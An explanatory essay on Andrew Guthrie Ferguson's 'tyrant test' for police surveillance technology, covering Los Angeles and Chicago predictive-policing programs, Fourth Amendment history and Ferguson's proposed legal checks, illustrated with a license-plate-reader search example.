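# Andrew Guthrie Ferguson's "Surveillance and the Tyrant Test"

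## What is the tyrant test, and why did Ferguson reject the approaches before it?

The tyrant test is a proposal for deciding which surveillance technologies the police may use. In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (*Georgetown Law Journal*, 2021), Andrew Guthrie Ferguson asks lawmakers to assume that a tyrant will get hold of the technology and abuse it. They may allow it only if people and institutions outside the police already have the power to stop or punish that abuse, so a tool's danger alone doesn't decide whether it is allowed. Ferguson means the test as guidance for writing laws. He doesn't offer it as a reading of the Constitution or expect judges to decide cases by it.

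Ferguson teaches law at George Washington University and, according to the podcast Back in America, used to be a public defender. Most of his scholarship is about "big data policing", which means mining large stores of data to guide police work. His 2017 book *The Rise of Big Data Policing* covers some of the same programs as the article.

Ferguson models the test on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution because its drafters had lived under a government they thought tyrannical. The amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and sets conditions for warrants, which are judges' orders permitting a search or an arrest. Before issuing a warrant, a judge must find probable cause, a justified suspicion that the search will turn up evidence of a crime or that the suspect committed one.

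Before proposing the tyrant test, Ferguson examines three existing attitudes to police technology, which he calls the trust, trap and technocratic lenses. He admits that they overlap and that he doesn't speak for the activists whose views he places under one of them.

### Leaving it to the police

The trust lens is Ferguson's name for leaving surveillance technology to the judgment of the police, which he considers the American default. The country has almost 18,000 law enforcement agencies, but by Ferguson's count in 2021, only a little over twenty jurisdictions had any democratic check on the adoption of new surveillance tools. This is partly because people defer to police expertise, and partly because few people outside a police department can examine a proprietary algorithm and hardly anyone reads purchasing records. Some vendors have also made police sign agreements not to reveal a tool's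 existence, even to judges.

Ferguson's evidence that trust fails comes from two cities that were early adopters of predictive policing, the use of past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. Saunders and colleagues (2016) add that such a program typically also includes a strategy for preventing the forecast crime, which matters in Chicago's case.

Los Angeles came first with LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), which began in 2011 with federal money. Half of the program sent extra patrols to areas with a lot of gun crime, and the other half listed people the department called Chronic Offenders. Analysts gave a person 5 points for gang membership, 5 for being on parole or probation, 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun and 5 for a violent crime on their record, plus 1 point for each "quality police contact" in the previous two years.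 Someone on probation whom the police considered a gang member therefore had 10 points without any violent crime on their record. In 2017 the department changed two of the items to give 5 points for each violent-crime arrest and each incident with a gun in the previous two years.

Each police area was supposed to list its twelve highest scorers. Officers might then write to someone on the list, knock on his door or check that he was following his parole conditions.

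The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) is the main evidence of how badly this worked in practice. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had zero points. Only 255 had a detailed score, and 44 percent of those had at most one arrest for a violent crime, although the program was meant for violent repeat offenders. Ferguson's main text applies this figure to arrests of any kind, which makes the problem sound worse than it was. Of the eight areas the inspector general's staff visited, five took names on informal referral from officers and two ignored the point system altogether. No document the department supplied defined a "quality" contact, but staff explained that it meant an interview card involving a gun.

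In a couple of other places, Ferguson claims more than the audit supports. He writes that it found LASER encouraged unconstitutional stops. The inspector general wrote that the instructions on stops lacked precision, because one document said that stops should be lawful "in many situations" when it should have said all. Ferguson also says the program reproduced existing racial disparities. On the active list, 53 percent of people were Latino and 31 percent Black, compared with 49 and 34 percent of people the department had arrested for serious violent crimes. These numbers are consistent with his claim, but they aren't evidence that LASER widened the disparities. Being on the list also didn't bring most people much contact with the police. Officers who went looking for them to make contact or check on their parole failed to find them about 70 percent of the time.

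The audit does support the narrower point Ferguson needs. The police wrote a rule for choosing whom to watch, many of them didn't follow it, and this came out only after outsiders pushed. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a group of local activists, published a critical report in May 2018 and asked for the review, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. The city's civilian Police Commission then ordered the review, so Los Angeles did have some oversight, but the commission acted seven years late.

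The department suspended the list of people in August 2018. Police Magazine (2019) reported the following April that the police chief, Michel Moore, planned to scrap it, while Courthouse News reported that the department would rework its location strategies. Ferguson says LASER ended completely in 2020, but that could only be true of the zones.

Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, or Heat List, worked on a larger scale. Academics at the Illinois Institute of Technology wrote an algorithm that ranked people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot. It used their age, their arrests for drugs, weapons and assault, whether they had been the victim of an assault and, in early versions, gang membership. The first list had about 400 names. It grew to more than 300,000 because the police began scoring almost everyone they arrested. Ferguson notes that at its height, more than half of the city's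 Black men in their twenties had a score.

*Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (Hollywood, McKay, Woods and colleagues, 2019), a wider study of the department's technology by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found the list of little use, for reasons that Ferguson sets out. The model forecast risk over eighteen months, and refreshing its data took several months and sometimes years, whereas a quarrel can turn into a shooting in days. It also flagged too many people to act on. Ferguson puts the number at high risk at more than 10,000, though the passage he quotes from the report gives the number as "a few thousand". Officers had made home visits and sent warning letters to some of those on the list, but the department had no specific intervention for the people the model flagged. A deeper problem was that arrests depend partly on where officers go and whom they stop, so a model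 built on arrests partly forecasts the behavior of the police.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) dates the shutdown to 1 November 2019, after $3.8 million in federal grants. Ferguson writes that the city canceled the list after RAND's audit exposed its flaws, though he concedes in a footnote that the link isn't causal. Even that order is uncertain, because RAND's report is dated 3 December 2019, a month after the shutdown. The federal grant period had ended on 30 September. The department may well have seen RAND's findings early, but the end of the grants explains the shutdown at least as well.

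Ferguson concludes that the trust-based approach failed, but he leaves open whether the technologies did too. He also grants that two big cities don't represent American policing. His most telling observation is that Chicago later dropped its list but kept a network of more than 30,000 cameras feeding into district control rooms, with no more outside supervision than before. The RAND researchers had endorsed much of that equipment.

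### Banning it

The trap lens is Ferguson's name for the view that police will always turn new surveillance against the less powerful, and that lawmakers should therefore ban it. The view rests on the history of American policing, including the slave patrols of the South, the breaking of strikes and the monitoring of civil rights activists. Ferguson concedes that there was no period in which police power spared Black and poor people.

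People who hold this view tend to reject regulation as well as trust. Hamid Khan, who founded the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, calls policies on transparency and oversight a "template for mission creep". The reasoning is that once a city approves rules for a program, the police can claim the community consented to it, and an officially approved program is easier to expand than to remove. Ruha Benjamin, in her book *Race After Technology*, adds that designers build existing inequality into software without noticing. Legal scholars such as Amna Akbar tie surveillance to a larger effort to move power from the police to Black and other marginalized communities.

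By 2021 the campaigns had led San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Boston to ban their governments from using facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. Microsoft, IBM and Amazon also stopped selling it to police in 2020. Ferguson ranks the city bans among the clearest legislative victories over any surveillance technology.

Ferguson's reply assumes that some police will exist for the foreseeable future, which he thinks most people will concede. Those police will take reports of burglaries, and someone has to explain why their administrators shouldn't study the reports for patterns. Any position short of a complete ban on such analysis means drawing lines between permitted and forbidden uses, which is regulation. Ferguson would still require the police to show that a tool is needed and harmless. He admits that a strict abolitionist can consistently reject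 his assumption, but he doesn't think a complete ban on policing is politically feasible soon.

The rest of the reply is a case study of the fight over PredPol, a company whose software marked 500-foot squares on a map where burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars were likely. Officers patrolled the squares when they had no calls to answer. Campaigners in Los Angeles attacked the software as racist, partly because, they said, it learned from arrests, especially drug arrests, which reflect where police already patrol. The researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac had shown in 2016 that this kind of algorithm would send police disproportionately to minority neighborhoods if given drug arrest data from Oakland. But Ferguson points out that in Los Angeles the software used the type, place and time of reported crimes, and never used arrests or drug crimes. People report burglaries and car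 thefts for insurance, so those figures depend much less on an officer's discretion.

PredPol's founders found in their own research that it mirrored the disparities already present in Los Angeles policing. Ferguson doesn't conclude that it was fair, because he thinks a tool that fails to improve on those disparities isn't worth having. Another objection was that nobody could tell whether PredPol worked. The inspector general summarized an earlier trial, which found that patrols guided by the software cut expected crime by 7.4 percent, twice the reduction that human analysts achieved. But when the inspector general tried to check the program in ordinary use, two tracking systems gave 3,877 and 901 hours for the time officers in a single area had spent in the marked squares. About three quarters of visits in one month lasted under a minute.

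The activists later changed their argument. They had expected the squares to be concentrated inside Skid Row, a very poor district of Los Angeles, but found them clustered around its edge, where they seemed to fence the residents in. This new complaint doesn't depend on arrest data, so Ferguson's correction doesn't refute it.

The department dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing its budget. Ferguson thinks the real reasons were community pressure and the lack of evidence. Either way, the police made the decision, and no law stopped them from signing with another vendor. Ferguson adds that the department's strategic plan called for more data-driven patrols, but the plan covers 2019 to 2021, so it isn't evidence of what the cancellation led to. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and began to advertise transparency.

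This is a good argument against treating a canceled contract as a victory. It is a weaker argument against bans, because Los Angeles never passed one. When a city council forbids facial recognition, as San Francisco's did, the police no longer decide whether to use it while the ordinance lasts. Ferguson's case against the trap lens rests mainly on his earlier point about line drawing.

### Regulating it

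The technocratic lens is Ferguson's term for regulating surveillance through use policies, impact reports, audits and expert oversight. He had himself campaigned for such laws, including in a 2020 newspaper article urging Washington, D.C., to pass one, and had helped academic centers draft model policies for police departments.

The leading example is Community Control Over Police Surveillance, or CCOPS, a campaign led by the American Civil Liberties Union. Its model law bars city agencies from adopting a surveillance technology until the local legislature approves it. The law also calls for impact reports, use policies, annual audits and public hearings, protects whistleblowers, and provides legal remedies when officials break the rules.

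Seattle has such a system. The city passed its ordinance after an outcry over two small drones and a set of waterfront cameras, which it had introduced without proper public notice. Before the city can adopt a new tool, staff must write a surveillance impact report on its consequences for privacy and for different communities. The city holds public meetings and takes comments, and the council reviews the technology before approving it. Later reports cover how agencies use the technology and whom it affects. These rules apply to every branch of city government and to technologies already in use.

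The paperwork is so heavy that Seattle's reviews fell well behind even with a full-time chief privacy officer and a staff of specialists. A smaller town could hardly afford that staff. Ferguson worries more about who ends up in charge. Elected members cast the final vote, but privacy professionals control the analysis they vote on, and the people under surveillance get a comment period. Remedies can also be weak. New York's version, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, made the police publish use policies for dozens of technologies they had kept secret, but it has no real means of enforcement. The CCOPS model does include remedies, so this fault belongs to particular laws more than to the whole approach.

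Audits have a similar weakness, which Ferguson illustrates with ShotSpotter, a company whose street microphones detect gunfire. It invited the Policing Project at New York University to review its privacy practices and accepted its advice, including keeping audio for thirty hours instead of seventy-two and hiding the sensors' locations from the police. But the reviewers looked only at privacy, not at whether the alerts were accurate or what happens when officers arrive in a Black or Latino neighborhood expecting a gunman. And because the buyer decides how to use the equipment, one city was able to use it to find illegal fireworks, against both the audit and the company's own guidelines.

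Ferguson also gives audits too much credit when he writes that those in Los Angeles and Chicago showed the programs to be beyond reform. The inspector general in Los Angeles recommended tighter selection rules and better record-keeping, and praised the department for already working on a revised list. The program ended only when the police chief, under public pressure, decided to end it. If anything, this helps Ferguson's case, since an auditor who can only recommend changes depends on someone with power to make them.

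Ferguson considers the New York and CCOPS laws a modest improvement on the status quo. They suit a city whose officials mean well but make avoidable mistakes, such as training a face-matching system mostly on white men. They offer less protection against officials who mean harm, because those officials can also complete impact reports and the executive can rewrite internal policies. Ferguson would therefore keep the authorizing law but add rights that individuals can enforce and powers for bodies that the police don't control.

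## What does Ferguson take from the history of the Fourth Amendment?

Ferguson's distrust of officials who do harm while following the rules goes back to the general warrant of the eighteenth century, which let officials search widely without naming a particular suspect, place or thing. American colonists knew it best as the writ of assistance, which customs officers used to look for goods on which nobody had paid duty. The writ was named for its command that constables and anyone else present "be assisting" in the search. An officer with a writ could enter a house, ship or shop merely because he suspected it held such goods. Customs officers in the colonies had a reason to be zealous because they kept a third of the value of what they seized, as the law professor Thomas Davies explains in *Recovering the Original Fourth Amendment* (1999).

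In 1761 James Otis, a Massachusetts lawyer, challenged the writs in court. He argued that they violated the common law, the rules English judges had built up case by case, and that the statute authorizing them was therefore unconstitutional. He complained that the writs put "the liberty of every man in the hands of every petty officer". Otis lost, and when the colonial legislature passed a bill against general warrants the next year, the governor vetoed it.

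Ferguson faults these warrants as overbroad, because they had no limits of place or time; arbitrary, because the officer holding one decided whom to search; and invasive, because they allowed searches of people's homes and private papers. They resemble a license plate database that records every passing car and that any officer can search on a hunch.

Ferguson acknowledges that scholars disagree about much of Fourth Amendment history, but he calls two principles "(almost) uncontested". The amendment responded to a threat of tyrannical power, and it responded to surveillance that was authorized but oppressive. The second principle matters more for the tyrant test because abuse can be lawful, so clearer rules and better audits may not be enough to prevent it. Parliament had authorized the writs of assistance, and a court had upheld them.

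### Why a statute isn't enough

Davies starts by asking why Americans bothered to ban general warrants in the Fourth Amendment when they already considered such warrants illegal at common law.

English courts had ruled against such warrants in the 1760s, after the government used them to identify the people behind publications it considered seditious. The king's messengers arrested more than forty men over one issue of a paper called *The North Briton*. The opposition politician John Wilkes and his supporters sued, and juries awarded them damages. But the judges had left open whether Parliament could legalize general warrants, and in 1767 Parliament reauthorized the writ of assistance. Davies concludes that the framers, the men who drafted the Constitution and its first amendments, feared that American legislatures would do the same. Customs duties were to be a main source of government revenue,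 and a legislature short of money might be tempted. George Mason, the main author of Virginia's declaration of rights, described those rights as "paramount to the power of the legislature".

Ferguson concludes from this history that a legislature's approval can't be the only safeguard. A city council can approve a camera network openly and by a large majority, and the police can then use it oppressively without breaking any law. So he would add outside powers and individual rights to the authorizing law.

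One weakness of the analogy is that the framers protected their ban from legislatures by writing it into a constitution, while Ferguson would put his checks into ordinary statutes, which a later legislature can repeal.

Davies also gives less support to Ferguson's larger theme of tyranny. He thinks the framers were worried about customs officers searching houses, and probably not about a future legislature using general warrants to persecute political opponents, as the English government had done to Wilkes. They saw an officer's lawbreaking as a personal wrong, for which the victim could sue the officer as they could sue anyone else, rather than as an act of the government. On this reading, the amendment was a narrow ban on general warrants, and the system of interlocking checks that Ferguson sees in it is largely his own construction.

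### Slavery and Reconstruction

Ferguson also draws on Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when Congress redefined the relationship between the states and their residents. The rights of the founding era had done nothing for enslaved people. Davies notes that several Southern states had statutes setting up slave patrols, mostly left over from colonial times, and that two of those states, Georgia and South Carolina, adopted no declarations of rights.

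The patrols and other agents of the law watched enslaved people constantly and controlled where they could go. As the campaign against slavery grew, Southern states also used searches and arrests to silence abolitionists and suppress their writings. After emancipation, Southern states tried to restore something close to slavery through laws called the Black Codes. These laws required that Black workers who broke labor contracts be arrested and returned, forbade Black servants to leave their employers' premises, and let officials hire out Black children and people who couldn't pay vagrancy fines. Police stopped and seized people to enforce the codes, and the law authorized them to do so, as it had authorized the customs officers of the 1760s.

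Ferguson bases this history on the work of the late law professor Andrew Taslitz, whose account he calls definitive. Taslitz argued that the Republicans who debated the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires states to provide due process and equal protection, had these practices in mind. Congress had effectively outlawed the Black Codes in the Civil Rights Act of 1866, and the amendment was partly meant to ensure that the act was constitutional. During the debates, Senator Howard listed freedom from unreasonable searches and seizures among the privileges of national citizenship. Taslitz also thought the Republicans closely connected that freedom with the freedoms of speech and movement, because Southern governments had attacked all three together.

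The Constitutional Accountability Center's *We Do Not Want to Be Hunted* (2020) reads the amendment similarly, treating curbs on police abuses as one of its central purposes. The book *The Fourth Amendment* offers a more radical reading, in which the amendment originally did little more than make federal agents follow state law when they searched or seized. On this reading, the limits on state officials came from the Fourteenth Amendment, which required them to obey state law and not to discriminate, and barred legislators from giving them excessive discretion. If that is right, Ferguson's argument has less support in the founding than he thinks and more in Reconstruction, since most American police work for states and cities, and excessive discretion is what he objects to.

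In the Reconstruction history, the tyrant is no longer the colonists' distant king but Black Southerners' own state and local governments, which acted under local law and with the support of most white voters. These governments are a much better model for a city police department, and their role explains why Ferguson wants protection against racial discrimination built into the test. The history fits less well with his wish to give neighborhoods power over surveillance, because the remedy in the 1860s was national law that overrode local majorities. In his defense, he wants to give that power to the neighborhoods that the police watch.

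### From private papers to digital data

Ferguson also draws on an older idea, that some things should stay out of the government's reach no matter who authorizes a search. His example is private papers.

Ferguson draws on *Entick v. Carrington*, an English case. Government agents had ransacked the home of John Entick, a political dissenter, looking for written proof of sedition. Entick sued them, and in 1765 Lord Camden ruled in his favor. Camden remarked that English law allowed no search of papers even to convict a murderer or a robber. Ferguson, following scholars such as Morgan Cloud, interprets this as protecting papers because they record what a person thinks, so that reading someone's diary invades their mind as well as their house. On this interpretation, no warrant, however specific, could have justified the search.

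Ferguson says that people condemned the searches of Entick and Wilkes even though they were "duly authorized". But as Davies describes *Entick*, Camden held the warrant illegal because nothing in common law or statute allowed any magistrate to issue it. Camden added that the legislature could make such searches lawful. His ruling fits Davies's account of what the framers feared, but it is poor evidence that no law could authorize a search of papers. However, Camden seems to have said in one of the Wilkes trials two years earlier that even an act of Parliament couldn't justify such a search.

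The idea reached its high point in the United States in 1886, when the Supreme Court relied on *Entick* in *Boyd v. United States* to hold that a court order for business records violated the Fourth Amendment. Ferguson thinks the decision confirms the original view, and he cites the legal scholar Donald Dripps, who pointed out that the justices' lives had overlapped with those of the founding generation. According to Dripps, the government could still seize stolen papers, obscene books and criminal libels under *Boyd*.

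Davies thinks *Boyd* stretched the original understanding. He believes the framers cared about the personal and domestic sphere, and he attributes the later protection of commercial interests to the Court's pro-business activism in that period. *Boyd* is the leading American precedent for keeping the police out of people's diaries, but it was about business records, which, if Davies is right, the framers may not have meant to protect so strictly.

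The Court later abandoned the special protection for papers, which Ferguson says has had little force for almost a century. The justices have become more protective of digital information, as Arnett (2023) recounts in *Black Lives Monitored*. They ruled against the police for tracking a car by GPS in *United States v. Jones* (2012), searching an arrested man's phone in *Riley v. California* (2014), and collecting a phone's location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). In all three cases the problem was that the police had no valid warrant. An officer who gets one can still read the messages and notes on a suspect's phone, which are the closest thing many people have to private papers.

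Ferguson would go back to the stricter rule and apply it to data. He suggests that legislatures could put documents on home computers and smartphones off limits, even to an officer with a warrant. They could do the same for data from smart devices that record the questions people ask at home or monitor their intimate habits. He thinks the case for protection is strongest when data reveals someone's family life, politics or religion. Legislatures could do all this by statute, without any court changing its reading of the Fourth Amendment.

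Under the ban, detectives couldn't read even a murder plan saved on a home computer. Ferguson accepts that the police would lose incriminating evidence and admits that law enforcement would probably find the proposal "anathema". He also concedes that the ban's limits would be hard to define, and he doesn't try to define them. The exceptions that survived under *Boyd* suggest that a workable ban would need exceptions too.

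The argument about private papers hardly touches the police data systems that made the tyrant test seem necessary. Risk lists, PredPol's maps and street cameras don't draw on anything much like a diary. A ban on searching private documents would leave all of these systems running, so the rest of Ferguson's scheme would have to control them.

### Does the history support the test?

Ferguson quotes the law professor Carol Steiker, who wrote that when the amendment was written, "nothing even remotely resembling modern law enforcement existed". According to Roots (2001), professional police first appeared in America almost half a century after the Constitution's ratification. Before that, private citizens mostly enforced the law themselves, with a few constables and sheriffs to call on.

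The framers could control a constable by controlling his warrants because, as Davies explains, he had little power to search or arrest without one. During the nineteenth century, courts and legislatures gave officers much wider powers of their own, and today police can do a great deal without asking a judge. A system copied from 1791 would therefore not cover most of what they do. But the same history can make Ferguson's suspicion seem more justified. Roots argues that the framers would have abhorred the power that modern policing gives the state, and Davies says they wouldn't have expected officers to have so much discretion unless general warrants had become legal.

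Akhil Amar disagrees with the usual account at a more basic level, arguing in *Fourth Amendment First Principles* (1994) that the amendment doesn't require warrants at all. It requires searches and seizures to be reasonable, and it limits the warrants that judges issue. He notes that none of the early state constitutions had an explicit warrant requirement, and that in 1792 Congress gave federal marshals the traditional power to make some arrests without a warrant. Juries were supposed to judge whether a search was reasonable, in lawsuits for damages against the officers. Warrants got in the way because they protected officers from liability. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes the same point by calling the warrant "the constable's friend".

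Davies rejects much of this. He finds no general standard of reasonableness in the law of the period, and thinks "unreasonable searches and seizures" was a hostile label for what officers did under general warrants. Amar's main legal evidence from the time is a remark by the English judge Lord Mansfield about whether officers had held a man for an unreasonable time. Davies points out that Mansfield went on to say even a reasonable time would have been no justification. Donohue (2016), in *The Original Fourth Amendment*, also disagrees with Amar, arguing that the founders expected officials to have a specific warrant before entering a home.

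Davies makes the stronger argument about the word "unreasonable", but Ferguson doesn't need to choose a side because he wants to use both warrants and juries as models for modern checks. Borrowing from both sides means he can't determine from the history how much weight to give a judge's approval and how much to give a jury's.

Arnett objects to what the amendment has become. He argues that Fourth Amendment law often "facilitates the very practices it should limit", especially the surveillance of Black protest movements. The Supreme Court has generally refused to protect what people expose to the public, and it has interpreted public exposure very broadly. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), it allowed police to look into a fenced yard from a plane at 1,000 feet, on the grounds that any member of the public could have done the same.

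Arnett thinks this makes it very hard for protesters to challenge facial recognition. In 2020 the New York police used it on video from a demonstration to track down Derrick Ingram, a Black activist accused of hurting an officer's hearing with a megaphone. Dozens of officers came to his apartment, and a drone hovered outside his window. The case was later dismissed. The amendment also restrains only the government and those acting for it, so it is unclear how it applies to companies that gather social media posts and sell them to the police.

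Ferguson thinks it is fair to ask why anyone should copy the Fourth Amendment, and he agrees that in modern practice it has failed to restrain the government. The best reply available to him comes from Arnett, who blames the courts' interpretations much more than the amendment's wording. A legislature can write a statute that avoids those interpretations, for example by protecting people's movements in public. But Ferguson acknowledges that even the original version was little use to anyone without the legal standing, education or status to sue an official, and that millions of people were enslaved.

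Ferguson's general answer to the historical objections is that he uses the amendment as a metaphor and a model for design. Historical parallels, he writes, offer "guidance, but not clear justification". He argues about doctrine in *Digital Rummaging* (2024), where he says that courts ask the wrong questions when they decide Fourth Amendment cases by looking for trespass or a reasonable expectation of privacy. The tyrant test doesn't depend on that argument.

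This answer works, but it concedes a lot. Davies doubts that "first principles" drawn from the amendment can give valid answers to specific modern questions, and Ferguson more or less accepts that in his disclaimer. If the history is only a source of ideas, it can't show that a city ought to adopt the test, and a police chief who prefers to be trusted can disregard James Otis. Ferguson has to show that abuse is likely and that his checks would prevent it. The recent record in Los Angeles and Chicago is better evidence that abuse is likely than anything that happened in 1761.

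He doesn't always keep to his own disclaimer, either. He writes that the founders saw surveillance through a tyrant lens "and so should we", and suggests that the constitutional plan may require legal structures to prevent tyranny by surveillance. A metaphor can't support these claims about what the Constitution demands. Whichever scholar is right about warrants and juries, the history does support the more modest claim that legal authority doesn't prove a power is safe, since the writs of assistance and the Black Codes both gave officials legal authority to do what they did.

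## What must a surveillance technology have in place to pass?

The tyrant test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the police to have the technology. They must show that a system for dividing power over it already exists and would curtail a tyrant's use of it. A promise to set one up later isn't enough, so a police department couldn't justify getting license plate readers in January by promising an oversight board in June.

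To pass, a surveillance technology must have structural checks in place, most of them powers that people outside the police can use to stop or punish misuse. Ferguson gives seven of them headings: legislative, executive, judicial, rights-based, local participatory, equal protection and systemic. He counts only six in the text, because "systemic" is his word for how the other six work together. He would write all of them into the law that authorizes the technology.

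### Permission and written rules

Under the legislative check, police couldn't use any surveillance technology until an elected body, such as a city council, had passed a law specifically allowing it. Departments could no longer bring in new tools through pilot projects or quiet purchases. CCOPS ordinances already work much like this.

The executive check covers what officials must do once they have permission to use a tool. They would publish rules for its use, audit its likely effect on civil rights before adopting it, train officers in its limits and certify that it is accurate and effective. They would also report to the legislature, community oversight bodies and the public. Unlike the other checks, the police and their superiors would run much of this one themselves. Ferguson admits that rulemaking concentrates control among people who already have power. He keeps the check because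 published rules and reports make the other checks easier to use. For example, someone suing over a misused camera needs to point to a rule that the police broke.

### A judge's approval

The judicial check would require police to get a warrant for many searches aimed at a particular person, such as running a suspect's photo through a facial recognition system or collecting data from someone's smart devices. Police already get warrants to put GPS trackers on cars and to obtain phone location records. Since 2015, the Justice Department has required federal agents to get one before using a cell-site simulator, a device that can track phones.

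For some tools, Ferguson suggests a super warrant modeled on the Wiretap Act, the 1968 federal law on listening in on private conversations. Under it, a judge would have to approve the search, the crime would have to be a serious violent felony, and the police would first have to find that methods without the technology don't help.

Ferguson (2021) had already worked out the details in *Facial Recognition and the Fourth Amendment*, where he applied the idea to face tracking, which means searching a city's camera footage for one person. Police would also have to explain why they expected to find the suspect in that particular footage and how they would limit the collection of bystanders' images, for instance by deleting them. He offered this only as a fallback. He preferred to prohibit face tracking altogether, because he thought it lacked the "structural checks", later described in the tyrant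 test, that would keep police from using it against dissenters and marginalized communities.

Ferguson has given differing assessments of how much protection a super warrant gives. In the facial recognition article, he says the wiretap process has run for decades "without significant complaint", but in the tyrant test article he concedes that wiretapping keeps expanding and that approval has become routine. He still recommended a similar law for new surveillance tools in a podcast interview, Legal Talk Network's *Your household devices are tracking you but who else is watching* (2026), saying that Massachusetts had adopted a loose version for facial recognition and that it had "worked fine". But in his slides for a talk that May, *Your Data Will Be Used Against You*, Ferguson (2026) labels such a law "weak" and lists an outright ban on obtaining sensitive digital communications as the strong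 option.

Both kinds of warrant require probable cause, which Ferguson calls "not terribly protective". The Supreme Court has refused to say how high the probability must be. When a law professor asked 166 federal judges to quantify it, their answers ranged from 10 to 90 percent, and most fell between 30 and 60. The police can meet such a standard and still be wrong about half the time. But the requirement does create a record, because an officer has to state under oath why the search is justified before knowing what it will turn up. This makes it harder to invent a reason afterward.

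### Restricting searches instead of collection

Requiring police to have probable cause before they collect data would in effect ban plate readers, street cameras and every other system that is always on. A plate reader photographs every car that passes, and no judge could find probable cause against all those drivers.

Ferguson proposes a use restriction, an idea he takes from other scholars. The police could keep collecting the data, but they would need a warrant to search it. To get one, an officer would have to show probable cause that someone had committed a crime and that the database held something useful about it. Fourth Amendment law has traditionally focused on how the police obtain information much more than on what they do with it later, but a legislature can regulate both.

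This concedes a lot to the police, because the city still ends up with a record of where everyone drove, and that record may outlast the rules on searching it. Ferguson's wording also makes his distinction unclear. He writes that the test would disallow "mass collection of geolocational data", which fairly describes a plate reader network. He presumably means that police couldn't search such data without a target, since otherwise his own solution would be illegal.

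### Lawsuits, neighborhood juries and racial audits

Under the rights-based check, individuals and community groups could sue if the police went beyond what the law authorized, broke their own policies, violated First or Fourth Amendment rights or discriminated by race. A court could order the police to stop, award damages or do both.

Ferguson doesn't think existing remedies are enough, for reasons he gives in the facial recognition article. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police arrested a man because a database wrongly showed an open warrant for him, and then found drugs and a gun. The Supreme Court refused to exclude the evidence because the error was merely negligent. Lawsuits for damages usually fail too, partly because qualified immunity shields officers from many claims. Ferguson therefore wants the authorizing law to waive immunity, provide for lawyers' fees and let groups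 sue on behalf of the people affected. One of his models is an Illinois statute that lets residents sue over the illegal collection of biometric data, such as face scans.

The fees matter a good deal. A 2026 Oregon law lets people sue the vendors of license plate readers. OPB's *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (2026) quotes Ky Fireside, an organizer who served on a working group about the readers, saying that anyone who tried would need "some very powerful lawyers" willing to work on contingency. Ferguson accepts that, even with fees, lawsuits can only remedy abuse after it happens, and that plaintiffs would have to persuade a jury that the misuse had harmed them.

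The local participatory check is the most unusual part of the scheme. Twenty-three residents, chosen at random as if for jury duty, would decide whether their part of the city got the technology. Ferguson's model is the grand jury of colonial America, which could start investigations and levy taxes, and didn't work for the prosecutor. His surveillance jury could reject a tool that the city council had authorized, so one neighborhood might have a camera network that the next had refused. The closest existing body he cites is Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, but its members are appointed and it covers the whole city.

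Ferguson is vague about who would vote. In one passage experts guide the twenty-three residents, and in another the experts and residents decide together. This matters because he faults the technocratic approach for giving experts too much control. *Strike everything amendment to H.B. 2917, relating to government mass surveillance network* (Nguyen, 2026), a proposal in the Arizona Senate, avoids the problem by requiring local voters to authorize a surveillance network before police deploy it. But in a citywide vote, the rest of the city could outvote the neighborhood with the most cameras.

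The equal protection check would require the proponent to show, before adoption, that the technology doesn't discriminate by race, including through factors that only look neutral. Later audits would examine how it worked in practice, and people could use the results in court. Ferguson points out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, already tests facial recognition for racial bias. But he doesn't say who would decide before adoption whether a technology passes, or how large a disparity would make it fail.

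### The getaway car

Ferguson's example of a permitted search is one for a bank robber's getaway car. He gives it only a sentence, but his rules are specific enough to work out much of the remaining detail. The example is also realistic, because plate readers are widely used. LAPPA's *Model Automatic License Plate Recognition System Act* (2026) cites a federal survey from 2020 in which every police department serving more than a million people reported using them. Watford reports that one vendor, Flock Safety, says it has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states.

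Most of the checks would apply before the city put up a camera. The council would pass a law permitting the plate readers and saying what they were for, and the police would publish a policy on who could search the data and how long they would keep it. Surveillance juries would then vote neighborhood by neighborhood, so the network might have gaps that the robber could drive through. People who only drive through a neighborhood would have no vote there, even though its cameras would record them. The racial audit would have to cover where the cameras stood and whose plates officers looked up, because cameras that read every plate perfectly can still be concentrated in Black neighborhoods.

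Now someone robs the bank, and a witness writes down the getaway car's plate number. A detective tells a judge about the robbery and that the car probably passed several plate readers as it left. The judge can issue a warrant to search for that plate. Even a super warrant, which has stricter rules, might allow the search if the robbery counted as a violent felony and the detective had first tried something simpler, such as visiting the car's registered owner.

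A stolen car is a closer case, because an ordinary warrant would cover it but a super warrant, which requires a violent crime, wouldn't. Ferguson asks only for the ordinary standard when police search a plate database, so the search would probably go ahead. Washington State's 2026 law also allows police to use plate readers for stolen vehicles, felonies and gross misdemeanors, according to *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026), from the campaign site Ban the Cams.

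A judge would have to refuse a request for data on every car parked outside a protest or a gun show, because attending either isn't a crime. Ferguson pointed out in his podcast interview that a plate reader outside a gun show would produce a list of likely gun owners without anyone creating a database of them. An officer who wanted to know where his ex-wife had been driving wouldn't get a warrant either, and if he searched anyway, she could sue.

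Police also couldn't run software over the whole database to look for odd journeys, because a warrant has to start with a crime and a search like that is looking for one. In The Record's *‘Your Data Will Be Used Against You’*, an interview about his 2026 book, Ferguson says that investigations have begun because an algorithm flagged a car's movements as suspicious, and officers then stopped the driver on a pretext such as speeding.

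The hardest case is a robbery in which nobody saw the license plate, so the detective wants a list of every car that passed the bank within ten minutes. The request meets both of Ferguson's requirements, because a crime occurred and the robber's car is probably in the data. Yet it exposes dozens of innocent drivers and lacks the individual target he says a search should have.

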